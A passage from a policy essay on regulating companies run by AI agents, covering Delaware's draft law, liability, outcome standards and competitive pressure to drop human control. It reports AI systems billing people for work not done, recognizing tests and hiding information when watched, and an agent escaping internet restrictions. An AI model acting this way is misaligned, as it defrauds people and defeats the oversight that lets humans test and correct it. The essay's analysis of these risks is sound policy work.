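The company might also be in a business that shouldn't exist. If it earns $50,000 a year before any accident, the owner's expected gain is $30,000 a year, while society's expected loss is $150,000.

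More capital would help, because once the owner had more than $5 million at risk, her expected loss would exceed the price of the precaution and she would buy it. A $150,000 precaution would also be worthwhile for society, but she would buy it only if she had more than $7.5 million at risk. She would have reason to buy every worthwhile precaution only if her capital covered the whole harm. The draft requires enough capital for the line of business, which could support a high minimum, but a high minimum would also keep out small firms.

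Compulsory insurance needs less cash. Before adding its own costs, an insurer would charge about $200,000 a year to cover the whole $10 million, and very little once the company had taken the precaution, so the owner would save money by taking it. But this works only if the insurer can check that the precaution has been taken and estimate the risk, and nobody has a long accident record for companies run by agents. The draft permits insurance but does not require it.

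Read literally, the duty to add capital would make the owner face the whole loss if she had the money. In the sandbox, however, the owner is itself a company. It must also prove when it applies that it is adequately capitalized, but if it holds only the same $1 million minimum, injured people can recover about $2 million from the two companies combined. The owner's expected loss rises to $40,000, and the precaution still costs the owner more than it saves.

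In an earlier article, Shavell argued that safety regulation has an advantage over liability when injurers can't pay for the harm they do. In the AIC's case, the committee could make the $100,000 precaution a condition of admission. But it would have to know that the precaution existed, and the company is more likely than the committee to know that.

### The dispute over the liability shield

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on autonomous commerce would fail and that, without a legal home in the United States, such commerce would move offshore to anonymous systems beyond any court's reach. Giving an agent a legal form creates a "defined target" for damages and makes its conduct traceable. In *Agents, Inc*, Kevin Werbach also supports new legal arrangements, arguing that tort, contract and agency law alone can't close the accountability gap because the law also needs ways to identify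 who is responsible and to ensure that money is available.

A registered company does make the defendant easier to identify. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether several agents that act closely together count as one, and someone who sues an AIC doesn't need to know. But the argument about offshore systems is less convincing, because people who want to stay anonymous have little reason to apply to a state committee. Firms that would otherwise have used agents themselves are more likely to apply, and they can already be sued. A company worth $500 million can pay in full if its agent does $10 million of damage, but if it first moves the agent into an AIC with $1 million, the injured may get only that $1 million.

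The draft both provides a liability shield and defines where liability lands. Its drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join would be to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. But Patibanda-Sanchez, in a comment repeated in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, says the state isn't trying to shield liability but to "define where exactly liability lands".

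Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" that nobody has justified well, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that there is no overarching plan for dealing with the fallout from such companies, and that it is unclear from the proposal whether the gatekeepers would keep out hazardous businesses. Baker and Bruner are right that the most important choices are missing, since the draft has no capital figure and no list of excluded risks beyond banking. But the draft is stricter on capital than existing law, because an ordinary Delaware limited liability company needs no minimum capital, so a firm can already put an agent in a nearly empty subsidiary.

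James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, wrote to the governor in October. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he fears the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also complains of secrecy and warns of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use the rules to shut out competitors. His complaint about secrecy is fair, because the text keeps participants' records from the public. Capture is also a real possibility. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that the official who would run the scheme announced it with the founder of the firm building it. Delaware would also collect $1,000 a year from every AIC, while other states are competing for its companies.

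Another legislature could choose differently. A bill in Argentina would let AI agents own and operate a company with no shareholders, but The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that a human would still be liable for the company's debts. That person would have a strong reason to watch the agents, though few people could pay if the company owed $10 million.

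### A named manager

Critics of the AIC also argue, as Fasken explains, that companies behave partly because the people in them fear for their reputations, jobs and liberty. Britain's senior managers regime uses that fear deliberately. It began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve holders of the most senior posts, and each has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can fine or ban her, but only if they show that she didn't take the steps they could reasonably expect of someone in her position.

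In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer system, and a significant proportion of them had problems with their accounts. Five years later, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised the software's supplier. A benefits director who buys AI agents and waits 60 working days for changes is in a similar position.

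Such a rule changes the incentives in Shavell's problem. A named manager doesn't pay for the $100,000 precaution herself, but she risks her career if the company leaves it out, so she has a reason to press for it even if the owner would save money without it. The owner can still overrule her. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording each warning before the decision and naming whoever overrides it.

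The Delaware draft requires an applicant to name an individual as its point of contact, and it requires the AIC to give its registered agent the name of an individual who represents the member. Neither person has to understand the AI agent or answer for a particular area of its work. The committee must decide whether the applicant has "an adequate understanding" of what it wants to test. Because the applicant is a company, that understanding could be spread over several people, as in the board with 500 agents, and none of them might meet the tracing condition.

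A named manager could also become a scapegoat. The British rule offers some protection, because regulators check her fitness in advance and can't penalize her for every failure in her area. The rule would be harder to apply to agents, because bankers have long experience of supervising suppliers, but nobody has settled how many planted test files make a reasonable check on 500 agents. The regime also needs a manager with real authority, so an AIC whose only named person forwards letters has nobody suitable for the post.

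### Agents that refuse to break the law

Liability and personal penalties work through people who might be careless or absent when the agent acts. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more direct safeguard in their 2025 article "Law-Following AI". They want developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for tell them to. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that would loyally commit crimes for its principal. They argue that the law can place duties on an agent without making it a legal person or giving it rights. Other scholars of AI and law, writing in The Conversation, also suggest teaching AI systems to obey the law.

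The proposal would restore a check that an organization loses along with its human staff, who could refuse unlawful orders. If a minister ordered the benefits agents to deny people money that the statute entitles them to, law-following agents would not obey. They might also take the $100,000 precaution if a safety rule clearly required it, even if the owner had little at stake.

It is harder to decide when agents should refuse to act if the law is unclear. Before Robodebt began, government lawyers doubted that income averaging was lawful but weren't certain. If agents refused whenever a lawyer had doubts, they could block many lawful policies, and ministers would be bound by the agents' reading of the statute. But agents that refused only clearly unlawful actions might have sent out the debt letters. A workable design would have agents stop and refer serious doubts to a person with legal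 authority, which requires the organization to still have such a person.

A regulator also can't assume that agents already follow the law, since one of the models in Bottleneck Labs' test billed strangers for work it hadn't done. The Delaware General Assembly draft doesn't require an AIC to use a law-following agent. It requires participants to obey every law they aren't exempt from, but requires the manager only to comply with the operating agreement and the AIC chapter.

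### What the draft keeps of human direction

Governor Matt Meyer said on a call-in show that the aim was to "make sure we have some human control over the technology", according to WHYY. The member keeps more power than the phrase "AI-run company" suggests. She can amend the statement of purpose at any time, change the agent's structure, abilities and training, read every record and dissolve the company. Under the June draft, only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction.

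An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, which prevents a simple chain of companies with agents at every level. But the member can be an ordinary company that leaves its decisions to agents, so the draft doesn't guarantee that the human whose name must be on file makes any decisions.

A member is liable for business that she *should* have known was outside the company's purpose. This gives her a reason to pay attention, since leaving the log unread won't protect her. But she can limit her exposure by writing a broad purpose. An AIC formed "to process disability claims under the agency's current rules" could expose her to liability the day after the rules change, while one formed "to provide administrative services" probably wouldn't. The draft requires a "reasonably detailed" statement of purpose, and the officials who read the statement will decide how much detail is enough.

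The draft is weakest at checking whether the agent's conduct changes when its instructions do. A member can file a new statement of purpose, and the manager can record its actions under that statement, but no one has to compare those actions with what the agent would have done under the old one. The committee may attach conditions when it admits a company, so it could require each participant to run a day's work under both the old and new purposes and send the Administrator the decisions that changed.

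## Judging organizations by outcomes instead of by human control

A process standard is a rule about how an organization must reach its decisions, such as a regulator's requirement that a company run the same claims under its old and new purposes. An outcome standard is a rule about the results the organization must achieve. Under a pure outcome standard, the benefits agents could decide claims by any method, as long as they wrongly refused few enough people.

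### The case for counting errors

If the clerks wrongly refused 300 people a day before the agents replaced them, bringing the clerks back to restore human control would deny money to 200 more entitled people a day, or 44,000 a year. A similar choice could lead to deaths where AI drives cars or reads cancer scans.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that regulators should compare AI's mistakes with those of the people who do the work now. They describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the street at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but couldn't work out what she was. The person responsible for monitoring the car and taking over was allegedly watching television on her phone. Having a human overseer didn't prevent this death, though one crash can't show whether software or people drive more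 safely.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires clerks or an overseer for each decision, so the argument is strongest against rules that do. But its defenders can extend it to tracking and tracing too. Suppose one agency has a director who understands her agents and can redirect them, and it wrongly refuses 100 people a day. Another has agents that nobody understands or can redirect, and it wrongly refuses 50. A claimant who didn't know which agency would get his file would have good reason to hope for the second. Anyone who prefers the first has to justify the director's control to the 50 additional people her agency wrongly refuses each day.

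### Technology, performance and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of an organization's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules prescribe methods or equipment, and management-based rules require an organization to plan how it will achieve a public goal, so both are process standards. Performance-based rules are outcome standards because they prescribe results.

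| Kind of rule | What it might require of the benefits agency | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Translate every foreign medical letter before an agent reads it | Organizations work in similar ways, and their methods rarely change |
| Performance-based | Keep wrong refusals to 5 percent of all refusals | An outsider can measure the results at a reasonable cost |
| Management-based | Write a plan for finding and correcting wrong decisions, and follow it | Results are hard to measure, and organizations differ |

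American regulators adopted management-based rules for hazardous chemicals after the 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Chemical plants differ too much for one set of instructions, and no regulator would want to wait for explosions to judge whether a plant is safe. Since 1992, firms have had to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and audit their compliance every three years. Firms know their own plants best, but they may not want to look for costly improvements or carry them out. Coglianese and Lazer therefore think regulators will usually have to enforce both the planning and the follow-through.

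The benefits agency would need a mixture. Its supplier keeps changing the agents, so rules about methods would soon be out of date. A trained person can recognize most wrong refusals in six minutes, so a performance rule is practical for those. It's harder to measure whether the agents mislead callers or might one day leak everyone's medical records. Coglianese and Crum think performance tests are reasonable for AI with a narrow task, such as braking a car, but difficult for general-purpose models, whose uses are too varied. The agency's agents are general-purpose models in a fairly narrow job, but a test of their refusals covers only part of what they do.

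### From a measure to a sanction

A regulator who wants to enforce the 5 percent rule has to choose a measure, a threshold, a way of sampling and a sanction. The measure here is the share of refusals that are wrong. An inspector draws 300 of the day's 2,000 refusals at random, and his staff decide each claim again, which takes 30 hours. With 100 wrong refusals among the 2,000, they should find about

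300 × 100 ÷ 2,000 = 15

The number will usually fall between 8 and 22, because chance affects which files the inspector draws. If he fined an agency whenever he found more than 15, he would punish one exactly at the threshold on almost half of all days. If he acts only when he finds more than 22, he will wrongly accuse that agency on about two days in a hundred, and still catch an agency with twice the error rate on about 19 days in 20. Common errors are therefore easy to detect, as long as the staff checking the files can recognize them.

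The sanction gives the agency a reason to lower its rate of wrong refusals, but the agency may do so in ways the legislature doesn't want. If the agents approve all 400 claims with conflicting medical evidence, the rate falls from 5 percent of refusals to 1.25 percent (20 in 1,600). The inspector sees a large improvement, but the agency makes 320 wrong payments a day.

Regulators have made mistakes of this kind before. Coglianese describes two in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. American rules for medicine bottles originally required only that children couldn't open them. Many adults couldn't open them either, and some who managed to then left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The first airbag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. In both cases, regulators eventually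 added the missing group to the test. The benefits inspector could similarly sample approvals as well as refusals, but he has to anticipate the problem or discover it from the harm it causes.

### What a clean record proves

Sampling is much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose that each decision independently has a probability p of causing one. The chance of getting through n decisions without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians often set this chance at 5 percent:

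(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n cases produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule of three to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Even 300 refusals without an error would show only that the error rate was probably below 1 percent.

Suppose the disaster is an agent publishing every claimant's medical records, and the regulator wants to rule out a chance of one in a million per decision. At 10,000 decisions a day, that chance means a disaster about every 100 days. Ruling it out takes 3 million decisions without a disaster, or 300 days of the agency's work. An agency with that failure rate would average three disasters in that time, so having none is good evidence that the agency's rate is lower.

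Judging safety by outcomes can require a very large amount of data. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in "Driving to Safety" (2016) that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

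The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. If the supplier replaces the agents every 60 working days, no version decides more than 600,000 claims. Completing that many without a disaster rules out only disaster rates above one in 200,000 claims, or one every 20 working days. The decisions must also be independent, but 500 agents running on one model may all fail for the same reason. If changes in the law trigger the failure, and the law changes twice a year, 300 working days contain about three real trials, however many claims the agents decide.

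A regulator can get more information by counting warning signs. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes American nuclear regulators' use of measures such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and safety systems that are out of service. The AI-staffed agency could similarly count how often its software blocks an agent from exporting files. But somebody has to know which small failures lead to large ones, so either the regulator or someone at the agency needs the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

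### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a code that set out what buildings had to achieve. Builders could use new methods if a local authority or a private certifier accepted that the result would comply. Mediterranean-style houses soon became popular. Many had no eaves, and their outer walls were continuous sheets of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene, often with no drainage cavity behind them. Wind drove rain into the cracks, and the trapped water rotted the timber frames.

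Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that about 42,000 homes had failed and would cost NZ$11.3 billion to repair. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, note that many people see the affair as a classic example of how not to regulate by performance.

May thinks this puts the blame in the wrong place. Similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. The authorities in Vancouver stopped the use of the cladding until they had updated the code. In New Zealand, the problem grew for years because the law didn't require inspections during construction and many certifiers were badly trained. Developers could also choose where to build and who would certify the work, which favoured the least strict places and certifiers. Layton adds that a fair estimate of the reform's cost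 would subtract from the repair bill any losses that would have occurred under the old rules. He thinks it is just conceivable that the reform did more good than harm.

May's explanation is convincing, but it doesn't justify a pure outcome standard. New Zealand set a goal for its buildings without reliably measuring whether they met it, and the inspections and competent certifiers it lacked were matters of process. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the regime adopted in 2004 was still performance-based but more conservative.

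The benefits agency is easier to judge than a house, because a trained person can spot a wrong refusal on the day it happens. Some other failures would take longer to appear. If the agents wrongly discourage a carer from claiming over the phone, she might not learn for years that she was eligible.

### Passing the test and failing on the road

Volkswagen deceived US regulators for years, even though the law set a precise limit on a car's nitrogen oxide emissions and manufacturers had to show in a laboratory test that their cars complied. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software designed to detect the test. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

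The agency had seen something similar before. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how manufacturers in the 1990s programmed heavy truck engines to meet the limit at the speeds and loads used in the test. After a long stretch on the open road, the engines switched to a setting that saved fuel and polluted more. Coglianese and Nash conclude that performance rules are only as good as their tests, and that regulators have to keep looking for evasion. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the agency announced that it would start screening cars for such software.

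When the benefits inspector checks for common errors, he samples decisions the agents have already made in real cases, so they can't know in advance which ones he will choose. This gives him an advantage over a laboratory. He loses it with rare disasters, because waiting for real ones would be reckless. He has to stage them, for example by sending the agents a fake request to export every claimant's file, and the agents may recognize the test.

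There is evidence that AI models can recognize tests and behave differently in them. In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, when they believed they were being tested. Both studies used artificial tasks and models that have since been replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often a current benefits agent would behave differently when tested. But they do show that a good result in a staged test may not carry over to ordinary work.

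Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to beat the emissions test, but an AI model may behave differently during testing without anyone having intended it. The law can treat intention as decisive. In July 2026, the English High Court ruled on the emissions of several other carmakers in litigation involving roughly 1.6 million claims. According to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), claimants must prove an intentional or impermissible purpose of making the car operate differently when it recognizes the test. Worse results on the road aren't enough. The ruling is open to appeal, and it is partly reasonable, since cold weather and steep hills can change a car's emissions without any cheating. But a regulator of AI agents who had to prove such a purpose would often fail. It would be better to limit how far results may differ between staged tests and real work, whatever the cause.

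### A kind master is still a master

Even perfect measurement of outcomes wouldn't answer the objection that an organization can produce good results without being under human direction. In "Republicanism" (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master isn't free. Even if the master never interferes, he could do so whenever he liked, so the slave depends on his goodwill. Pettit calls this domination, and thinks people are free only if those with power over them can't use it arbitrarily. By the same reasoning, people living under an agency that treats everyone well would still be unfree if nobody could stop it from treating them badly.

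Pettit thinks that only an agent, such as a person or an organized group, can dominate anyone, so a river that might flood isn't a master. If the minister can redirect the benefits agents but answers to nobody, she is the master. If the agency is a group agent in List and Pettit's sense and nobody controls it, the agency itself could be the master. If the benefits agents are only machines that nobody can steer, they would be more like the river. No human would then be directing the agency on voters' behalf, but Pettit's argument would not explain what was wrong with that.

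Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued, against Pettit, that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a slave whose master will almost certainly leave him alone has lost little freedom, though his enslavement is still wrong. A defender of outcome standards could likewise argue that people lose little freedom to an agency with an excellent record. Pettit replied that this view implies a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master. Similarly, claimants who learn that the agents favor long medical letters will have more success, but it would be odd to say they have gained any power over the agency. The rule of three gives another reason for doubt, since a good record under one minister's rules is weak evidence of what the agents will do under another's.

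The best reply in defense of outcome standards is that people direct an organization by choosing what to measure. If the agents ignore the minister's new policy on part-time jobs and trial shifts, the 300 people they refuse for those reasons each day count as wrongly refused, which brings the daily total of wrong refusals to 400. The inspector's sample of 300 should then contain about 60 wrong refusals instead of 15, and he can impose the sanction the same day. If the agency changes its conduct in response, the minister has directed it without knowing how a language model works.

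This is real human direction, and it refutes the claim that outcome standards leave people with no say. But it works only if someone tells the inspector's staff about the new policy. If the staff keep using the old checklist, they will still find about 15 errors and report that nothing is wrong. The agency must also be able to respond, because a fine doesn't help claimants if nobody can change the agents' criteria or correct the refusals by hand.

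She also directs the agency only on what she measures. If she cares whether the agents are polite to callers but no one counts rude calls, the sanction gives the agency no reason to make them polite. She can add measures, but she has to know what she wants before she sees it go wrong. Baum and colleagues' normative agenda has the same problem and the same remedy, regular inspection and revision.

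### The process an outcome standard needs

An inspector who leaves the agency free to choose its methods still has to impose some process rules, or he can't trust his figures:

- The agency has to record every decision, including approvals and calls that end without a claim, and let him draw the sample.
- People who can decide a claim without the agents' help have to check the files, and the agency can't be allowed to choose them.
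- The agency has to tell him when it changes the agents, so that he doesn't credit a new version with an old one's clean record.
- It has to report near misses and keep old versions for him to rerun.
- Someone has to be able to stop the agents before a disaster, because a penalty or damages afterwards may come too late, and the company may be unable to pay.

American meat regulation already combines process and outcome rules. Meat and poultry plants must identify where contamination could occur and plan how to control it. Government inspectors also take samples, which a government laboratory tests against an enforceable limit for salmonella. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators introduced such planning requirements.

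The combination still depends on inspectors who understand what they find and act on it. May reports that many of them lacked the microbiology training to judge the plants' plans. A beef plant owned by the food company ConAgra had repeated problems from January 2001, and inspectors failed to act. In the summer of 2002, the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat.

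## Whether a standard survives competition

Inspections, planted test files and staff who can decide a claim themselves all cost money. An organization without them can work faster and charge less, so it could take business from organizations that meet a standard of control. The standard could then disappear even if it protects people well.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make this argument about whole societies. They expect AI to become better and faster than people at many decisions, such as choosing investments and suppliers. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage and might go out of business. Governments face similar pressure. A state that relies on people for its defence or economic planning may fall behind one that gives more power to AI. Rulers may also prefer AI agents to officials because the agents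 don't build up power of their own or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and states have served people fairly well largely because they couldn't run without them. Workers could strike, soldiers could refuse to fire, and governments needed taxpayers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, other states could end up in the same position without anyone planning it. Regulation might not help much, because companies that profit from AI would spend some of the profit on influencing the law. Kulveit and colleagues base this argument on incentives and history, and don't measure how firms with more or less human oversight have fared.

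### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms compete to decide claims for benefits agencies. Each can keep people in charge of its agents or drop human control. The table shows invented figures for one firm's yearly profit, in millions.

| | Rival keeps control | Rival drops control |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps control | 5 | 1 |
| Firm drops control | 8 | 3 |

If its rival keeps human control, a firm raises its profit from 5 to 8 by dropping it. If the rival drops control, the firm raises its profit from 1 to 3 by doing the same. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm drops control whatever it expects the other to do, and both earn 3 instead of the 5 they would earn if both kept it.

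A penalty can change the result. A firm gains 3 by dropping control while its rival keeps it, so both firms will keep control only if the expected penalty is above 3. If a regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 6, because 0.5 × 6 = 3. If the regulator catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 30. But a company that can pay only 10 loses no more from a fine of 30 than from a fine of 10, so to deter it the regulator has to catch more than 30 percent of violations.

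A penalty that is slightly too low can leave one firm obeying the standard at its own expense while its rival profits from breaking it. Once one firm has dropped control, the other gains only 2 by dropping it too, before any penalty. If the expected penalty is 2.5, the first firm earns 5.5 by dropping control. The second earns 1 by keeping control and would earn only 0.5 by dropping it, so it keeps control.

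Regulators also make mistakes. Suppose this one fines half of the firms that drop control and a fifth of those that keep it. Dropping control then raises a firm's chance of a fine by only 30 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 10 to deter it. With a fine of 10, a firm that keeps control loses an average of 2 a year to undeserved fines and has 3 left, the same as each firm would earn with no standard at all. If the regulator can't tell the two kinds of firm apart, no fine is large enough, so a standard under this kind of pressure lasts only if outsiders can verify that firms follow it.

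*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) works out a similar dilemma about layoffs in detail. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and all the firms in the sector share the lost sales. With the paper's illustrative proportions, a worker costs $100 and the AI $30, so the firm saves $70. The worker spends half her income on the sector's goods and recovers 30 percent of her lost wages elsewhere, so the sector loses 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 in sales. With ten firms, the one that laid her off bears only $3.50 of this loss. It gains $66.50, while the firms together gain $35, and in the model it automates 1.9 times as much as would be best for their combined profits.

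More competitors make the problem worse, because each bears a smaller share of the loss. Voluntary agreements don't hold, because every firm gains by breaking one whatever the others do. Of the policies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on automation, equal to the part of the loss that each firm ignores ($31.50 per worker here), fully corrects the problem. Competition could affect control in a similar way if one firm's scandal reduced public trust in all of them. That would have to be shown separately, because the model includes neither scandals nor control.

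### Who loses power, and whether rivals can cooperate

The most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough. The author accepts that competition could concentrate power in a few hands, but doubts that it would leave everyone powerless unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued something other than what people wanted. Competition gives an owner a reason to stop supervising her agents but not to give up ownership, because she can tell them to make as much money as possible, never check on them, and still own the money they make.

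The author also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is well aligned and more competent than people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes how people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

This is a good objection to treating every reduction in oversight as a loss of human direction. Reading each decision is slow and expensive, so competition will push firms hard to cut back on it. Being able to change what the agents pursue costs much less, and an owner has her own reasons to want it. If keeping that ability cost a firm 0.3 a year instead of 3, and a firm that gave it up had an even chance of being caught, a fine above 0.6 would be enough to make keeping it worthwhile. However, an owner who never checks won't know whether her agents have changed course when she tells them to. Her continued ownership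 also doesn't help the claimants, who have no share in the firm.

Rivals might also cooperate without a regulator. The author of the notes points out that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that they will face one another repeatedly. Suppose that each of the two firms keeps control as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other has. Let d be the chance that the rivalry lasts another year. A firm's expected total profit is then

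Keeping control: 5 + 5d + 5d² + … = 5 ÷ (1 − d)

Dropping it now: 8 + 3d + 3d² + … = 8 + 3d ÷ (1 − d)

Keeping control is at least as profitable as dropping it when d is 0.6 or more, assuming the rival notices within a year. If the rival takes four years to notice, d has to be at least 0.88. The firms can do without a regulator, but they need to see what each other is doing. And if a single year's lead could put the rival out of business, it may never get the chance to punish the firm that dropped control.

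In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes the danger worse but omit the feedback that could slow it. People who are losing influence may organize, vote and strike while they still have some, and he thinks it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. The Australian response to Robodebt supports him, though it came after years of harm. Jedlička shows that forecasts should include opposition, but not that it would succeed.

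He also recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. The belief that human control can't survive competition could also fulfill itself if it persuaded managers to drop control early and legislators not to bother with penalties.

### What firms gain by cutting review

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of firms that cut human review with rivals that kept it, so there is no good evidence on whether those that cut it do better. The closest data come from the software company that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a shrinking share of the changes.

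The company reached its goal of doubling output per developer in the tenth month. Human review was one obstacle. After the order to double output, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same developers. Late in the study, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers rather than by getting them to work faster.

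The study shows why a firm would be tempted to cut review, but it didn't measure profits or customers, so it doesn't show that cutting review would help the firm beat its rivals. The company's managers also set its developers' goals, so the company gave up some review but not human direction.

The temptation may grow as AI improves. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes research in which adding people to an AI system lowered performance where the AI was better than they were and raised it where it wasn't. An overseer who almost never finds an error also has little reason to keep looking. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that giving people an incentive to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

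That tendency can also be a reason to leave decisions with people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) draws on work by Susan Athey and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that employees may stop gathering useful information if an AI usually decides. An organization may then do better by letting people decide, even though the AI predicts more accurately. The argument applies where staff can learn things the AI doesn't know, as front-line workers did during Robodebt. It is weaker for an organization that has already dismissed those workers.

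### A dropped pledge and several pauses

AI companies provide some evidence of how long a voluntary restraint lasts. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge concerned the safety of AI models, not who directs a company, but its removal fits the game, because a company with no lead that pauses alone may get the 1 while its rival gets the 8.

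Events later in the year fit less well. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, and OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Even Anthropic, months after dropping its pledge, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

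Leading companies can therefore pause despite strong competition. But OpenAI had its own reasons to pause. The attack was public, and by September a US senator was investigating it, so the company could expect some penalty for carrying on. Many customers also wouldn't want a model that exceeds its authority. These pauses suggest that penalties and self-interest can outweigh rivalry. They are weaker evidence that a company will keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage when outsiders couldn't tell if it broke it.

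The companies have also asked for rules that would bind their competitors. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September. Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the pace of progress. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

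A firm that would keep control if its rival did has good reason to ask for a common rule, because the rule could bring it 5 instead of 3. Large companies may also like rules that small competitors can't afford. Whatever the motive, the evaluators are the most useful part of the proposal, since they could let each company check whether the others were keeping their promises.

### Delaware, Texas and Nevada

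In the game, the penalty comes from a government with no stake in the result, but governments also compete for companies. Fees and taxes from companies registered in Delaware bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. According to Fasken, Texas and Nevada have challenged Delaware's lead over the past four years, partly by changing their company law to favour managers, and several well-known companies have moved there.

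Delaware's plan for companies managed by AI agents came out of this rivalry. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez called a new kind of company "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. When billionaire Mark Cuban posted in April that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the state's initiative. Fasken warns that Delaware or another jurisdiction might pass such a law more for the revenue than for any legal or technological reason.

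The direct revenue would be modest at first. At $1,000 a year each, 10,000 of the new companies would bring in $10 million, or half a percent of what Delaware already collects. The state has much more to lose if existing companies leave, so its stronger motive is probably to show businesses that its law keeps up with them.

The draft bill is weak evidence of a race toward lax rules, because it is stricter on capital than existing law. It is also unclear whether any large company asked for it. A better test would come if Texas or Nevada offered the same kind of company without the capital requirement. New Jersey lost a similar competition after it tightened its company law in 1913 under Governor Woodrow Wilson. It had been the favourite home of large American companies, but they turned to Delaware and didn't return when New Jersey reversed most of the changes a few years later.

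### Whether markets reward control

Defenders of markets can answer that a firm loses money by dropping human control. If agents without human control cause more accidents, the firm will pay damages, its insurer will raise the premium and its customers will leave. In the game, control would be the profitable choice without any fine if the insurer charged a firm that dropped it more than 3 extra a year.

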